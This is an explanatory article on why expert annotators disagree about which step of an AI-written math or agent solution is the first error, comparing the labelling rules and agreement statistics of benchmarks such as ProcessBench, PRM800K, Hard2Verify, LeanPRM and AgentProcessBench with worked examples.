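# Annotator disagreement over which reasoning step is the first error

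## What annotators are asked to do and how agreement is measured

A first-error label is a number that an expert assigns to a step-by-step solution. It gives the position of the earliest step that contains an error, or −1 if no step does. AI researchers collect these labels to test critics, which are models that check the long chains of working other language models write, especially in mathematics. Testing a critic requires solutions in which someone has already located the errors, and many benchmarks store exactly one location per solution.

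Experts often disagree about which step is the first error, and can do so even when they are all sure that the solution is wrong. The measured disagreement depends on what question the annotators answered and how their agreement is calculated.

### The task

For *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions that twelve open-weight models had written to problems from four public test sets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Each test case consists of a problem and a solution split into n steps, numbered from 0 to n−1. The annotator, and later the critic, returns the number of the earliest step with an error, or −1 if every step is correct. A label of 2 therefore points to the third step. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of 237 physics solutions, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) instead number the steps from 1 and write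 "null" for a solution without an error.

One of the ProcessBench cases asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution runs like this:

- s_0 recalls that cosine repeats every 360°.
- s_1 subtracts 360 from 568 and gets cos 568° = cos 208°.
- s_2 appeals to the symmetry of cosine about 180°, writes it as cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and concludes that cos 208° = cos(−28°).
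- s_3 uses the fact that cosine is even, cos(−θ) = cos θ, to replace cos(−28°) with cos 28°.

The label is 2 because the first two steps are true and the identity in s_2 is false. In fact, cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ, so for θ = 30° the two sides of the solution's identity are about 0.87 and −0.87. The step's description of cosine as symmetric about 180° is correct, but the formula for that symmetry is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which would have turned cos 208° into cos 152° and given the right answer, n = 152.

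The label also depends on where the steps begin and end. Models use line breaks inconsistently, sometimes producing fragments and sometimes long paragraphs that contain several inferences. Zheng and colleagues therefore had a language model re-split every solution into logically complete steps, and they dropped the solutions whose final answer changed in the process. If the solutions were split differently, the same error would have a different step number, and a solution with a few long steps gives annotators fewer places to disagree about.

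The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an examination and a tutorial. They did not have to solve the problems, only to find the earliest error in the model's solution. ProcessBench defines "error" broadly enough to include some missing justifications. The annotators hesitated when they were unsure how a problem should be solved, so the researchers gave them the reference solutions and told them to keep checking the model's work step by step.

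### Why only the first error

Step s_3 in the cosine example shows why labelling every step is difficult. Its identity is true and its inference is valid, but it operates on an angle that should not be there. One annotator could reasonably call the step correct and another could call it wrong. Zheng and colleagues make the same point with a solution that computes x = 2 where x should be 3. The algebra that follows may obey every rule and still use the wrong value. Such steps have no settled label without a further rule about inherited errors, which annotators don't need if they stop at the first error.

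In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had annotators label each solution only up to its first mistake. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions, with each step marked positive, negative or neutral. They wanted to compare training a model to judge solutions using feedback on the final result alone with training it using feedback on each step. For a correct solution, both methods provide the same information. For an incorrect one, both reveal that a mistake exists, and the step labels also show where it is. Labels after the first mistake would have given the step-by-step method a larger advantage in information. They also point out that, when there is no easily checked final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct takes the same work as finding its first mistake, so marking the location adds little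 work.

Annotators could instead mark the step that caused the wrong answer. Yeadon and colleagues decided against this because it requires a second, less reliable judgement about causation. In a boundary case from their instructions, step 2 of a solution says that a body falls from height 2R, when the problem says R, and the solution uses 2R from then on. Step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the numerical answer. The correct label is step 2. Other datasets use different criteria. *TrajAudit* (2026), which concerns AI agents that write software, has annotators record the "earliest decisive error step", meaning the step that leads to the failure of the whole task. That definition would favour step 7 in the falling-body solution.

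Under the first-error rule, the label depends on how large a flaw an annotator will tolerate. A strict annotator who objects to a small gap in step 1 will record 1, and the label then doesn't record a blunder in step 5 that every annotator can see.

### How a critic answers and how it is scored

Some critics are general language models prompted to read the problem and the numbered steps and return the index of the first wrong step. Others are process reward models (PRMs), trained to score each step for correctness. Lightman and colleagues multiply those scores to get a single solution score, which estimates the probability that every step is correct. A first-error benchmark needs an index instead, so Zheng and colleagues take the first step that the PRM classes as wrong. For PRMs with continuous scores, they chose the cut-off that gave the best result on the grade-school problems.

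They then compute two accuracies. Let a_e be the share of erroneous solutions for which the critic returns the labelled index, and a_c the share of correct solutions for which it returns −1. The headline score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · a_e · a_c / (a_e + a_c)

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the percentage of correct solutions a critic passes and the percentage of errors it locates, rather than of precision and recall as in information retrieval. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a critic cannot score well by passing everything or by flagging everything. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, for instance, passed 100% of the correct grade-school solutions and located 15.5% of the errors, which gives an F1 of 26.8, whereas an ordinary average would be about 58. A critic gets no credit for choosing a step close to the labeled one. If experts consider both step 3 and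 step 4 defensible and the label is step 3, a critic that returns 4 is scored the same as one that reports no error.

### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. The figure means little unless one knows whether the items are steps (right or wrong), whole solutions (some error or none) or first-error labels. Exact-step agreement is the share of solutions in which both annotators place the first error at the same step, counting only solutions in which both see an error. Agreement within one step also counts neighbouring steps as a match.

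Two people who each pick one of n steps uniformly at random choose the same step 1/n of the time and land within one step of each other (3n − 2)/n² of the time. For eight steps, that is 12.5% and 34.4%, so chance agreement is much higher under the looser measure. Yeadon and colleagues compared labels by physicists with labels that two language models produced in a structured debate. Where both named a step, they matched in 51.4% of cases, compared with 15.1% for uniform guessing.

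When the same study's eight critics worked without the reference answer, accepting a neighbouring step barely improved their performance relative to chance. It raised their mean localisation score by 0.111, but it raised the score of randomly placed flags by 0.136. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, the critics' scores were 0.199 for the exact step and 0.201 within one step.

Cohen's kappa applies the same kind of correction to two annotators:

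κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator used each label at their own overall rate but independently of the other annotator. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance. It can be low despite high observed agreement when one label is rare, as "wrong" usually is among individual steps. In the invented example below, two annotators judge two sets of 100 steps and disagree on eight steps in each. Errors are rare in the first set, while half the steps in the second are wrong.

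| | Errors rare | Errors common |
|---|---|---|
| Both call the step wrong | 1 | 46 |
| Only the first annotator does | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second annotator does | 4 | 4 |
| Neither does | 91 | 46 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |

In the first set, each annotator marks 95% of the steps as correct, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, or 90.5%. The observed agreement of 92% is barely higher.

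Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some attribute it to a flaw in the measure. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three raters classify 57 clinical trials. On one question, where nearly every trial fell into the same category, observed agreement was 0.842 but kappa was 0.042, with a confidence interval from −1 to 1. The paper recommends Gwet's AC1 instead, which was 0.881 on the same question. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* adds that raters may agree on the common category because they recognise it correctly, and that kappa does not account for this expertise.

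That is fair for many purposes, but less convincing for error labels. In the left-hand column of the table, AC1 would be about 0.91, even though only one of the nine flagged steps was flagged by both annotators. The 0.16 is more informative about whether they can locate errors. Reporting agreement separately for each label (specific agreement) is better still, and gives 2 × 1 / (5 + 5) = 20% for "wrong" and about 96% for "right".

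Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if the pooled labels were assigned at random. It works for any number of annotators and allows missing labels, so it suits projects where each annotator labels only some of the solutions. The analyst can also choose how heavily to weight different disagreements. The nominal form counts every mismatch equally, while a form based on the distance between step numbers counts 4 against 9 as worse than 4 against 5.

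In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026), pairs of annotators judged whether each step in 2,598 model answers to factual questions followed from the supplied evidence and the earlier steps. They agreed on 95.1% of steps. About 90% of the labels were "sound", so annotators assigning labels at random in that proportion would disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of steps. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, which gives 1 − 0.049/0.18, or about 0.73; the published value is 0.726. Specific agreement was 0.973 for sound steps and 0.754 for unsound ones.

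Correcting for chance does not make agreement comparable between studies that label different items. *TrajAudit* reports a kappa of 0.78 for the index of the decisive step. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, reports 0.691 for binary labels on single steps, which physicians produced by accepting or correcting a machine's proposal. These values do not show that the software annotators agreed better than the physicians, because the two groups answered different questions and starting from a shared proposal may well have brought the physicians' labels closer together.

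### From single steps to the first error

Agreement can be high per step but much lower per solution. Suppose two annotators agree on any given step 95% of the time, and disagreements at different steps are independent. They then agree on every step of an eight-step solution with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and on every step of a twenty-step solution with probability of about 36%. Under the same assumption, a critic that judges one step at a time and wrongly flags 3% of sound steps will raise a false alarm on about 31% of error-free twelve-step solutions.

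The independence assumption is rough. With an average per-step agreement of 95%, agreement on whole eight-step solutions could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. It would be 60% if no solution had more than one disputed step, and 95% if all the disputes fell in a few solutions where the annotators disagreed on every step. Some clustering is likely, because an annotator with a strict standard will apply it repeatedly, and a disagreement about a premise carries over to the steps that use it.

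In Chu and colleagues' data, almost no answer can have contained two disputed steps. Annotators disagreed on 4.9% of the 12,101 steps, or roughly 593, and 595 answers (22.9%) contained at least one disputed step. The answers averaged 4.7 steps, so if disputes were independent, about 21% of answers would have contained at least one. These answers were short and had the evidence attached, and the pattern may be different for longer mathematical proofs.

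Two annotators give the same first-error label if they agree on each step up to and including the first one that either of them flags, even if they disagree about later steps. If disagreement were equally likely at every step, annotators should agree most often when errors come early, as they often do in ProcessBench, and least often on error-free solutions, where they have to agree on every step. The ProcessBench annotators in fact reached agreement more readily on error-free solutions than on erroneous ones, so the rate of disagreement must be well above average near an error.

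The figures from Chu and colleagues suggest the same. Their annotators disagreed about at least one step in 22.9% of answers, but about whether the answer contained any unsound step in only 10.1%. In most of the remaining disputed answers, about one in eight overall, both annotators found something unsound but disagreed about which steps were at fault. Some of those disagreements will have been about steps after the first error, which a first-error label would not record.

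## Rules on true but unjustified steps and skipped reasoning

A solution may include a true step without justifying it, as when the model skips a routine calculation or states a known fact without proof. Two experts can agree about every fact in such a solution and still give it different first-error labels, because they disagree about how much a solution has to prove. Dataset builders have written rules for these steps, but the rules conflict, and some allow more than one answer.

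### A worked example

The invented solution below answers the problem "Find the sum of all primes p for which p² + 2 is also prime."

- s_0 tests p = 2, which gives 6, and p = 3, which gives the prime 11.
- s_1 states without proof that 3 divides p² + 2 for every prime p greater than 3.
- s_2 concludes that p = 3 is the only prime that works.
- s_3 adds that 9 divides p² − 1 for every prime p greater than 3.
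- s_4 gives the answer, 3.

The answer is correct. The claim in s_1 is also true, but the solution omits its short proof. A prime greater than 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, so its square leaves a remainder of 1, and adding 2 gives a multiple of 3. The claim in s_3 is false, since p = 5 gives 24, which is not a multiple of 9, but no later step uses that claim.

An annotator who wants a reason for every claim that matters will record 1, while one who marks only false statements will record 3. A third might record −1, reasoning that the argument up to s_2 works, the answer is right and s_3 is a stray remark.

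### Four written rules

Yeadon and colleagues' rule for their physics solutions gives the clearest result here. Their annotators mark the earliest step that contains a false statement about the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or the solution's earlier reasoning. Omitted derivations and plausible but unsupported claims do not count as errors, so s_1 is not an error. A false statement counts even if it is irrelevant to the answer, so the label is 3 (4 in their numbering). The rule is less clear about claims that annotators doubt but cannot refute, which may well come up in questions at the edge of what current models can solve.

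Zheng and colleagues list four typical kinds of error for ProcessBench: mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors. Completeness errors include missing conditions, constraints or "necessary justifications that affect the solution's validity". Whether s_1 has such an error depends on what "validity" means. If a solution is valid only when its text establishes the answer, the missing justification makes the label 1, because s_1 is the only step that rules out the infinitely many primes above 3. If a solution is valid when its argument works once a competent reader fills in the routine details, s_1 is acceptable and the label is 3.

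ProcessBench leaves some room for a label of −1. Zheng and colleagues describe their list of error types as non-exhaustive and encourage annotators to rely on their own expertise, so an annotator could apply the validity test to false remarks as well as omissions and accept s_3 because no later step depends on it. That reading is weaker, since the guidelines apply the test only to completeness errors and a false divisibility claim looks like an ordinary mathematical error. Annotators did not have to record which kind of error they found, so the labels alone do not show how many were given for a missing justification.

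*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. The benchmark contains 1,860 steps from 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly to recent olympiad problems. A step has to be correct and sufficiently supported, and the annotators' instructions list an "unfounded logical leap" among the errors. The label for the prime solution is therefore 1. The annotators also mark a step as incorrect if it depends on an incorrect one, so s_2 and s_4 are marked incorrect too.

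The detailed instructions are less strict than that summary. They require a step's conclusions to be "logically deducible from previous correct steps", and the claim in s_1 is deducible, although the solution never deduces it. They also cover "hand-wavy" steps, such as a remark that the second case of a proof follows by a similar argument to the first. Annotators have to check whether the omitted argument works, which suggests that they should accept the step if it does. An annotator who treated s_1 the same way would do the one-line check, accept the step and record 3.

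*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model writes a proof as a series of prose steps, each with a corresponding line of Lean code. If Lean rejects a line, and a second model judges that the fault is in the mathematics and not just the syntax, the matching prose step becomes the first error and all later steps count as incorrect. The paper describes the label as marking the first unjustified step. The most common type of error in its dataset is the "unjustified assumption", a claim that the preceding steps do not support.

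On that description the prime solution gets the label 1, but in practice the label would depend on Lean code that the reader of the prose never sees. If the Lean line for s_1 contained the remainder argument, Lean would accept it, and the prose step could count as correct even though it gives no proof. The second model checks that the prose and the code state the same mathematics, but a bare statement of a theorem can match a formal proof of it. In that case Lean would reject s_3, since a false claim has no valid proof, and the label would be 3.

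| Rule | When a missing justification is an error | Label for the prime solution |
|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | Never by itself | 3 |
| Zheng and colleagues | When it affects the solution's validity | 1 or 3, with some room for −1 |
| Pandit and colleagues | When the step lacks sufficient support | 1, or 3 if the annotator accepts any claim that checks out |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | At the first unjustified step | 1, or 3 if the Lean code supplies the proof |

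Some rules count only false steps as errors, while others also count true steps that lack adequate support. If a solution contains a false step, the stricter rule places the first error either at the same step as the looser rule or at an earlier one, because it counts every false step too. If no step is false, the looser rule gives −1 (no error), but the stricter rule may still mark a step.

A critic that flags unjustified steps as errors will tend to flag too early when judged against labels that mark only false steps. If the labels also mark unjustified steps, a critic that flags only false statements will tend to flag too late, or not at all. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues expect critics trained on their own labels to flag true but unjustified steps earlier than the ProcessBench annotators did. Careless mistakes by annotators would not consistently move the first marked error earlier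 or later.

### The case for each rule

The best argument for requiring support is that a proof has no final answer to check. Suppose the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes, and the whole solution is "There are infinitely many primes." The statement is true, so a rule that marks only false statements gives the solution −1, and a critic would earn credit for accepting it. That is clearly unacceptable for proofs. Pandit and colleagues point out that solutions at the International Mathematical Olympiad get full marks only if each step is correct and sufficiently supported. By their count, 78.5% of the solutions in Hard2Verify answer open-ended questions, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench.

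The problem is less serious for the physics solutions. Each of those questions has a definite answer, and Yeadon and colleagues label the correctness of the final answer separately from the first error. A solution that skips steps and reaches a wrong answer will still have its answer marked wrong. But a solution that gives a guessed right answer and little else would pass on both labels.

The argument for marking only false statements is that annotators should find it easier to agree about them. Anyone can check s_3 by computing 5² − 1, but there is no similar test for whether s_1 needs a proof. A teacher marking a school competition might want to see the remainder argument, while a number theorist probably wouldn't notice it was missing.

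Even the strictest annotator has to tolerate some gaps. Step s_2 omits that p² + 2 is greater than 3, which the argument strictly needs because 3 is divisible by 3 and still prime. Nobody would mark this as an error, since p² + 2 is at least 27 for the primes in question. A rule that requires support therefore needs a threshold for how much is enough, and words such as "necessary" and "sufficiently" do not provide one.

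Lean applies a precise standard, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues consider it an advantage that an external checker makes the criterion explicit and independent of the model under supervision. But Lean applies that standard to the code, so a mathematician who reads only the prose may need more detail than it gives, or may accept a step that Lean rejected.

There is little evidence that people agree more easily about false statements. None of these four projects had the same annotators label the same solutions under both kinds of rule. Yeadon and colleagues found that, even under their own rule, either of two adjacent steps could often be defended as the first error. Marking only false statements removes one source of disagreement but leaves others.

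The ProcessBench rule is a compromise. It keeps trivial omissions from filling the dataset and can still catch a solution that skips the central part of the argument. But annotators have to judge how much an omission matters, which seems about as difficult as the judgements about causation that Yeadon and colleagues avoided.

### Where to record an omission

Two annotators may also agree that a missing justification is an error but record it at different steps, because an omission has no step number of its own.

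In the prime solution, the natural step to mark as the first error is s_1, where the unproved claim appears. But 2 is a fourth defensible label, because an annotator could reasonably say that s_1 only states a true fact, as a textbook might, and that the error is using this fact in s_2 to exclude every other prime before proving it.

A later step can also support an earlier one. Suppose s_3 had claimed that 3, instead of 9, divides p² − 1. This is true, and it almost supplies the missing proof, because p² + 2 = (p² − 1) + 3. The Hard2Verify and LeanPRM rules both refer to support from earlier steps, so an annotator who found s_1 unjustified would still record 1. An annotator who read the solution as a whole might accept it and record −1.

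The same problem occurs in a real proof from LeanPRM. The theorem states that among any 1,985 distinct natural numbers whose prime factors are all less than 26, there are four whose product is a perfect fourth power. The proof classifies each number by which of the nine primes below 26 appear an odd number of times in its factorisation. This gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, and the product of two numbers with the same pattern is a perfect square.

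Step 5 is the claim that any n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns, supported by a sketched induction. Step 6 applies this claim to the 1,985 numbers and collects the square roots of the pairs' products. Step 5 is labeled as the first error. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that the induction is not worked out and that the argument as written does not justify the count. A critic trained on their data also flagged step 5, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol flagged step 6 as the first error. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and a critic trained on PRM800K flagged no errors in the proof.

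The label is open to challenge. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must share a pattern. Removing that pair leaves n − 2 numbers, which contain at least (n − 2 − 512)/2 more pairs, so the total is at least (n − 512)/2, as claimed. Step 5 describes most of this argument in words, and many readers would accept it.

Step 6 has a more serious gap. It assigns one pair to each square root and keeps the same count, but separate pairs can have the same root. For example, 1 × 36 and 4 × 9 both equal 6². The gap is easy to repair, because these two pairs already give four numbers whose product is 6⁴. Still, an expert could call step 6 the first unjustified step, even under the LeanPRM rule. The Lean code for step 5 already indexes the pairs by their roots, so the gap appears one step earlier in the formal proof than in the prose. The two models that flagged step 6 may have detected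 this gap or flagged the step for another reason.

Placing the error is even harder when a proof stops before it is finished. Another LeanPRM theorem concerns two or more quadratics of the form x² + a_i x + b_i, all with the same value of a_i² − 4b_i. The sum of any two of them has two distinct real zeros, and the task is to show that the sum of all of them does too. The proof derives a useful inequality, introduces S for the sum of the a_i in step 19, and ends there without producing the two zeros.

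Step 19 only defines a symbol, so it can't be false and needs no justification. It is still labeled the first error because the instructions for LeanPRM's second model assign the error to the last step when an argument is incomplete. The critic trained on LeanPRM data flagged step 19, while all the other models accepted all nineteen steps. The prompt instructed the models to judge each numbered step and then the proof overall, but it didn't include this convention, so a critic that correctly detected the missing ending would have had to guess which step to flag.

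The physics rule from Yeadon and colleagues treats such a case differently. It allows a solution to have a wrong answer and no clearly locatable error, so a solution that trails off without a false statement gets "null" for its first error. The Hard2Verify instructions describe the same difficulty for a proof that overlooks an entire case. The proof counts as incomplete, but there is no concrete step to mark because the missing text isn't in the model's output.

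### Disputes about justification in practice

Pandit and colleagues compared their annotators' labels with the output of Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, on several olympiad-level problems. They found that the model repeatedly accepted partial or under-justified claims, and they describe two cases.

In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality for a single input and then treated it as true in general. The annotators rejected the step because two polynomials can agree at one point without having the same coefficients. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step and didn't mention the generalisation.

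In the other case, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and used Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which concerns how evenly the fractional parts of an irrational number's multiples are spread. The annotators objected that the proof ignored numbers that are an even whole number plus a fraction below one third, such as 2.1. They also wanted the solution to specify the estimate it used and its choice of n. Seed-OSS-36B accepted this step too.

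Only the request for the estimate and the choice of n is purely about missing detail. Going from one input to all inputs is an invalid inference, and a proof that leaves out a case doesn't cover everything it claims to. ProcessBench annotators would very likely reject both. The physics annotators would probably also reject the inference from one input to all, if the step claimed that equality at one point was enough. So these cases mostly show a model missing errors that several of the rules would count.

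The annotators had instructions about support, but the critics' prompts did not include them. When a critic had to find the first error, its prompt defined an incorrect step as one that contains mathematical errors or logical inconsistencies, or that builds on earlier errors. A critic that followed this definition literally could accept an under-specified use of a theorem as long as the result was right. That would not excuse the one-point equality, but some of the disagreement between humans and critics on this benchmark may come from this difference in instructions. Yeadon and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their critics the same rules as their annotators.

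Disputes about justification also arise when nobody has to locate the error. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) studied how a model's reasoning changes when it loses part of its KV cache, the stored information about earlier text that it uses while generating. To measure how often correct answers came with faulty reasoning, they had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each output's reasoning was fully correct. A graduate-level annotator independently judged 400 of the outputs, which covered competition mathematics, science questions, medical calculations and fact retrieval from long documents.

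The two agreed on 94.6% of the outputs, with a kappa of 0.89, which leaves about 22 disputes. Ai and colleagues report that most of these were borderline cases, in which the reasoning missed a key derivation step, took an unsupported shortcut or gave an incomplete justification for a correct answer. They do not say how many disputes fell into each group. Because the comparison is between a person and a model, it shows which solutions are hard to classify but not how often two experts would disagree about them. The labels apply to whole solutions, so the 94.6% does not measure agreement on the exact step.

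The one dispute they describe in detail is of a different kind and resembles s_3 in the prime solution. A model calculates a patient's body mass index as 48/1.63² ≈ 18.13 and places it within the normal range of 18.5 to 24.9, although it is below that range. The model then uses the patient's actual weight and gets the right value for kidney function. Claude labeled the reasoning correct, but the human annotator did not, because their rule required every necessary visible step to be correct and consistent.

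The quotient 48/1.63² is about 18.07, so the calculation was already slightly wrong before the model compared the result with the normal range. If annotators had been asked to label the first error, and the two claims were in separate steps, they could have agreed that the solution contained an error but disagreed about whether the first one was the rounding or the comparison.

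## Rules on neutral steps, notation slips and repaired errors

The dispute over the body mass index concerned a false statement that did not affect the answer. Other steps are true but do not advance the solution. Annotators who mark only the first error must either accept such steps or count them as errors. Datasets that label each step separately often add a third, neutral category, which delays that decision until someone converts the labels into the index of a first error.

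### Positive, neutral and negative steps

Lightman and colleagues define the three PRM800K labels twice. In their main text, a positive step is "correct and reasonable", a negative step is "either incorrect or unreasonable", and a neutral label "indicates ambiguity". A step might be neutral because it is subtly misleading or because it is a poor but technically valid suggestion.

Their appendix defines a neutral step as one that is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets all those conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative.

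In the appendix version, an annotator first decides whether a step is acceptable, and then whether an acceptable step makes progress. If neutral steps count as acceptable, only the first judgement affects the first-error label, so two annotators can disagree about whether a step is positive or neutral and still name the same first error.

The line between neutral and negative matters much more, and the main text and appendix define it slightly differently. A poor but valid suggestion is neutral under the main text but negative under the appendix if "poor" means unreasonable. A correct step with a long, unexplained calculation seems acceptable under the main text but is negative under the appendix.

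OpenAI published the dataset with a worked example. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The solution's first three steps got these ratings:

- s_0 says that the aim is to find the largest integer that divides both numbers. The rating is 0 (neutral), because the step "isn't incorrect, but it does not make any progress".
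- s_1 proposes factoring both numbers into primes. The rating is again 0, although an annotator could reasonably have called this progress, since the solution goes on to use the method.
- s_2 claims that 200,000 = 2⁵ · 10⁴. The rating is −1 (negative), because the right-hand side is 320,000.

The first-error label is 2 if neutral steps count as acceptable and 0 if they count as errors. The label 0 marks a step that only restates the question. Deriving a first-error index from PRM800K therefore requires counting neutral steps as acceptable.

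### What the annotators did with neutral steps

In the first phase of the project, annotators rated several candidates for each next step. The solution continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none was positive. If every candidate was negative, annotators could write a step themselves. Lightman and colleagues report that solutions often got stuck in endless sequences of neutral steps that were reasonable but made very slow progress.

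The procedure changed in the second phase, which supplied about 95% of the labels. A model wrote whole solutions in advance, and annotators stopped at the first negative step. Neutral steps could still make a solution tedious to read, but the annotators' ratings no longer affected what the model wrote next.

The written instructions for the second phase call the three ratings Great, Okay and Bad. In one example, the problem is to find the last digit of 2^10000. A solution might start by listing 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4, 2³ = 8 and so on, and the first few lines are Great because they help reveal a pattern. The annotator should switch to Okay somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, because listing more powers only delays noticing that the last digits repeat.

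Under the same instructions, a step is Bad if it leads the solution into a repetitive pattern that should obviously stop. A solution that kept listing powers would therefore eventually contain a first error, even if every line were true. The instructions don't specify the power at which this happens, so two careful annotators could easily choose steps that are far apart.

They do set a rough limit of 30 seconds for checking a step. A step that requires pencil and paper is Bad because the solution hasn't explained it well enough. Under this rule, the unproved claim in the prime-number example could pass or fail depending on whether the annotator can do the remainder argument in their head.

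Annotators may also use their own judgement in the grey areas between ratings, without being completely systematic. This is a sensible way to collect 800,000 training labels quickly, but it is riskier for a benchmark, where one annotator's choice may decide whether a critic gets any credit for a solution.

### How neutral labels become scores

Lightman and colleagues kept all three labels for training. Their PRM learned to predict the probability that a step is positive, neutral or negative, so they could decide how to treat neutral steps when they scored solutions. They compared the options by having the PRM pick the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The table gives the share of problems where the chosen solution had the right answer.

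| Score for the whole solution | Neutral counts as positive | Neutral counts as negative |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| Lowest step score | 77.6% | 77.8% |

Counting neutral steps as positive hardly changes the results here. Across 500 problems, it adds four correct solutions when a solution's score is the product of its step scores, and loses one when it is the lowest step score. Lightman and colleagues used the product and counted neutral steps as positive.

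The result does not apply to finding errors. Ranking compares solutions to the same problem, and if most of them contain a few neutral steps, penalising those steps won't change the order much. A critic that has to identify the first error would do far worse if it treated neutral steps as errors, because it would often pick an opening remark like the one in the greatest-common-factor example.

Lightman and colleagues also used their large PRM to label training data for smaller models. They counted a step as incorrect if the large model gave the negative label a probability above 20%, so a step that the model labelled neutral with high confidence was not counted as incorrect.

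### Neutral steps in the work of AI agents

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar scheme to AI agents that use tools such as search engines and command lines. It contains 1,000 records of agents at work, with human labels on 8,509 steps. Each step is one complete message from the agent, including any tool calls.

A step gets +1 if it is factually correct and clearly advances the task. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, for example when the agent repeats itself or tries a valid web address and the page fails to load. It gets −1 if it is factually incorrect or counterproductive, for example when the agent misreads a tool's output, violates a policy or repeats a failed action without changing its strategy.

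The failed page has no real equivalent in a mathematical solution. An agent often has to try an action to find out whether it works, so Fan and colleagues added the neutral label to keep necessary trial and error from counting as failure. Neutral steps are fairly rare in their data, making up 2.6% of the steps in successful customer-service conversations and 10.2% in failed attempts at research tasks from GAIA, a test set for AI assistants.

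Fan and colleagues found that critics had more trouble with neutral steps than with correct or incorrect ones, and often labelled them correct. Trying several possibilities can receive any of the three labels: 0 for acceptable exploration, −1 for redundant attempts and +1 for a search that has to be exhaustive. Someone rating an agent's third search for the same fact has to decide which label applies.

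Fan and colleagues explain that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses or ignores a document it retrieved. But their prompt requires critics to judge each step on the information available at that point. The same prompt allows a 0 for an incorrect statement if nothing later relies on it, which a critic can only know by reading ahead.

These two instructions can lead to different first errors. Suppose an agent gets a date wrong in its second message, never uses the date, and makes a serious mistake in its sixth. A critic that avoids hindsight will mark the second message as the first error, while one that applies the exception for unused statements will mark the sixth. The benchmark's published definition of −1 covers factually incorrect steps and has no such exception. Fan and colleagues do not say whether the human annotators had the same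 wording as the critics.

### Errors that carry forward

Under the error-propagation rule, once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it is also labeled −1 until the agent explicitly corrects the error or moves to a subtask that doesn't depend on it. For example, if an agent misreads a customer's booking number, its later attempts to change that booking all count as errors, even if each tool call is otherwise well formed.

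This answers the question about the last step of the cosine example, where the solution applied a valid operation to a wrong angle. It changes a critic's accuracy over all steps, since one early mistake can determine many later labels, but not the first-error label, because later labels don't affect the position of the first −1.

Fan and colleagues tested the propagation rule by having models choose among eight attempts at each GAIA task. The models first selected the attempts that seemed to have succeeded, then compared the step ratings of those attempts. Removing the rule raised accuracy from 49.1% to 52.8% when DeepSeek-V3.2 did the rating. It lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 50.9% with the version of that model that reasons at length before answering, and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini 3 Flash.

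The published percentages are all consistent with a set of 53 tasks. If the set was that size, the changes amount to two, seven and three tasks, which is weak evidence for a general conclusion about the rule. The test also measures whether the rule helps models choose between attempts, but the rule was adopted partly to reduce ambiguity for annotators. Fan and colleagues did not compare annotators' agreement with and without it.

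### Notation slips

Some statements are false only because the writer expressed a true idea badly. The invented solution below answers the question "If 2x = 6, what is x² + 5?"

- s_0 writes 2x = 6 = x = 3.
- s_1 calculates x² = 9.
- s_2 gives the answer as x² + 5 = 15.

The correct answer is 14, so s_2 is wrong. Read literally, s_0 also contains a false equation, because it makes x equal to both 6 and 3. The writer evidently meant "2x = 6, so x = 3", and the next step uses the right value. A literal reader would record 0 as the first error, and a charitable reader would record 2. If the last step had given 14, the charitable reader would have recorded −1, and the two would have disagreed about whether the solution contained an error.

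The literal reading fits the physics rule from Yeadon and colleagues best. They count an incorrect equation as an error even if it doesn't affect later steps. But their definition refers to a step that "commits to a false claim", and an annotator could argue that someone who writes x = 3 and then uses x = 3 hasn't committed to x = 6.

PRM800K's instructions support either judgment. A step is Bad if it states anything wrong, even if most of it is right, but annotators are also supposed to focus on substance and avoid nitpicking. Under the prompt from Fan and colleagues, a critic could call s_0 neutral because no later step relies on the false equation.

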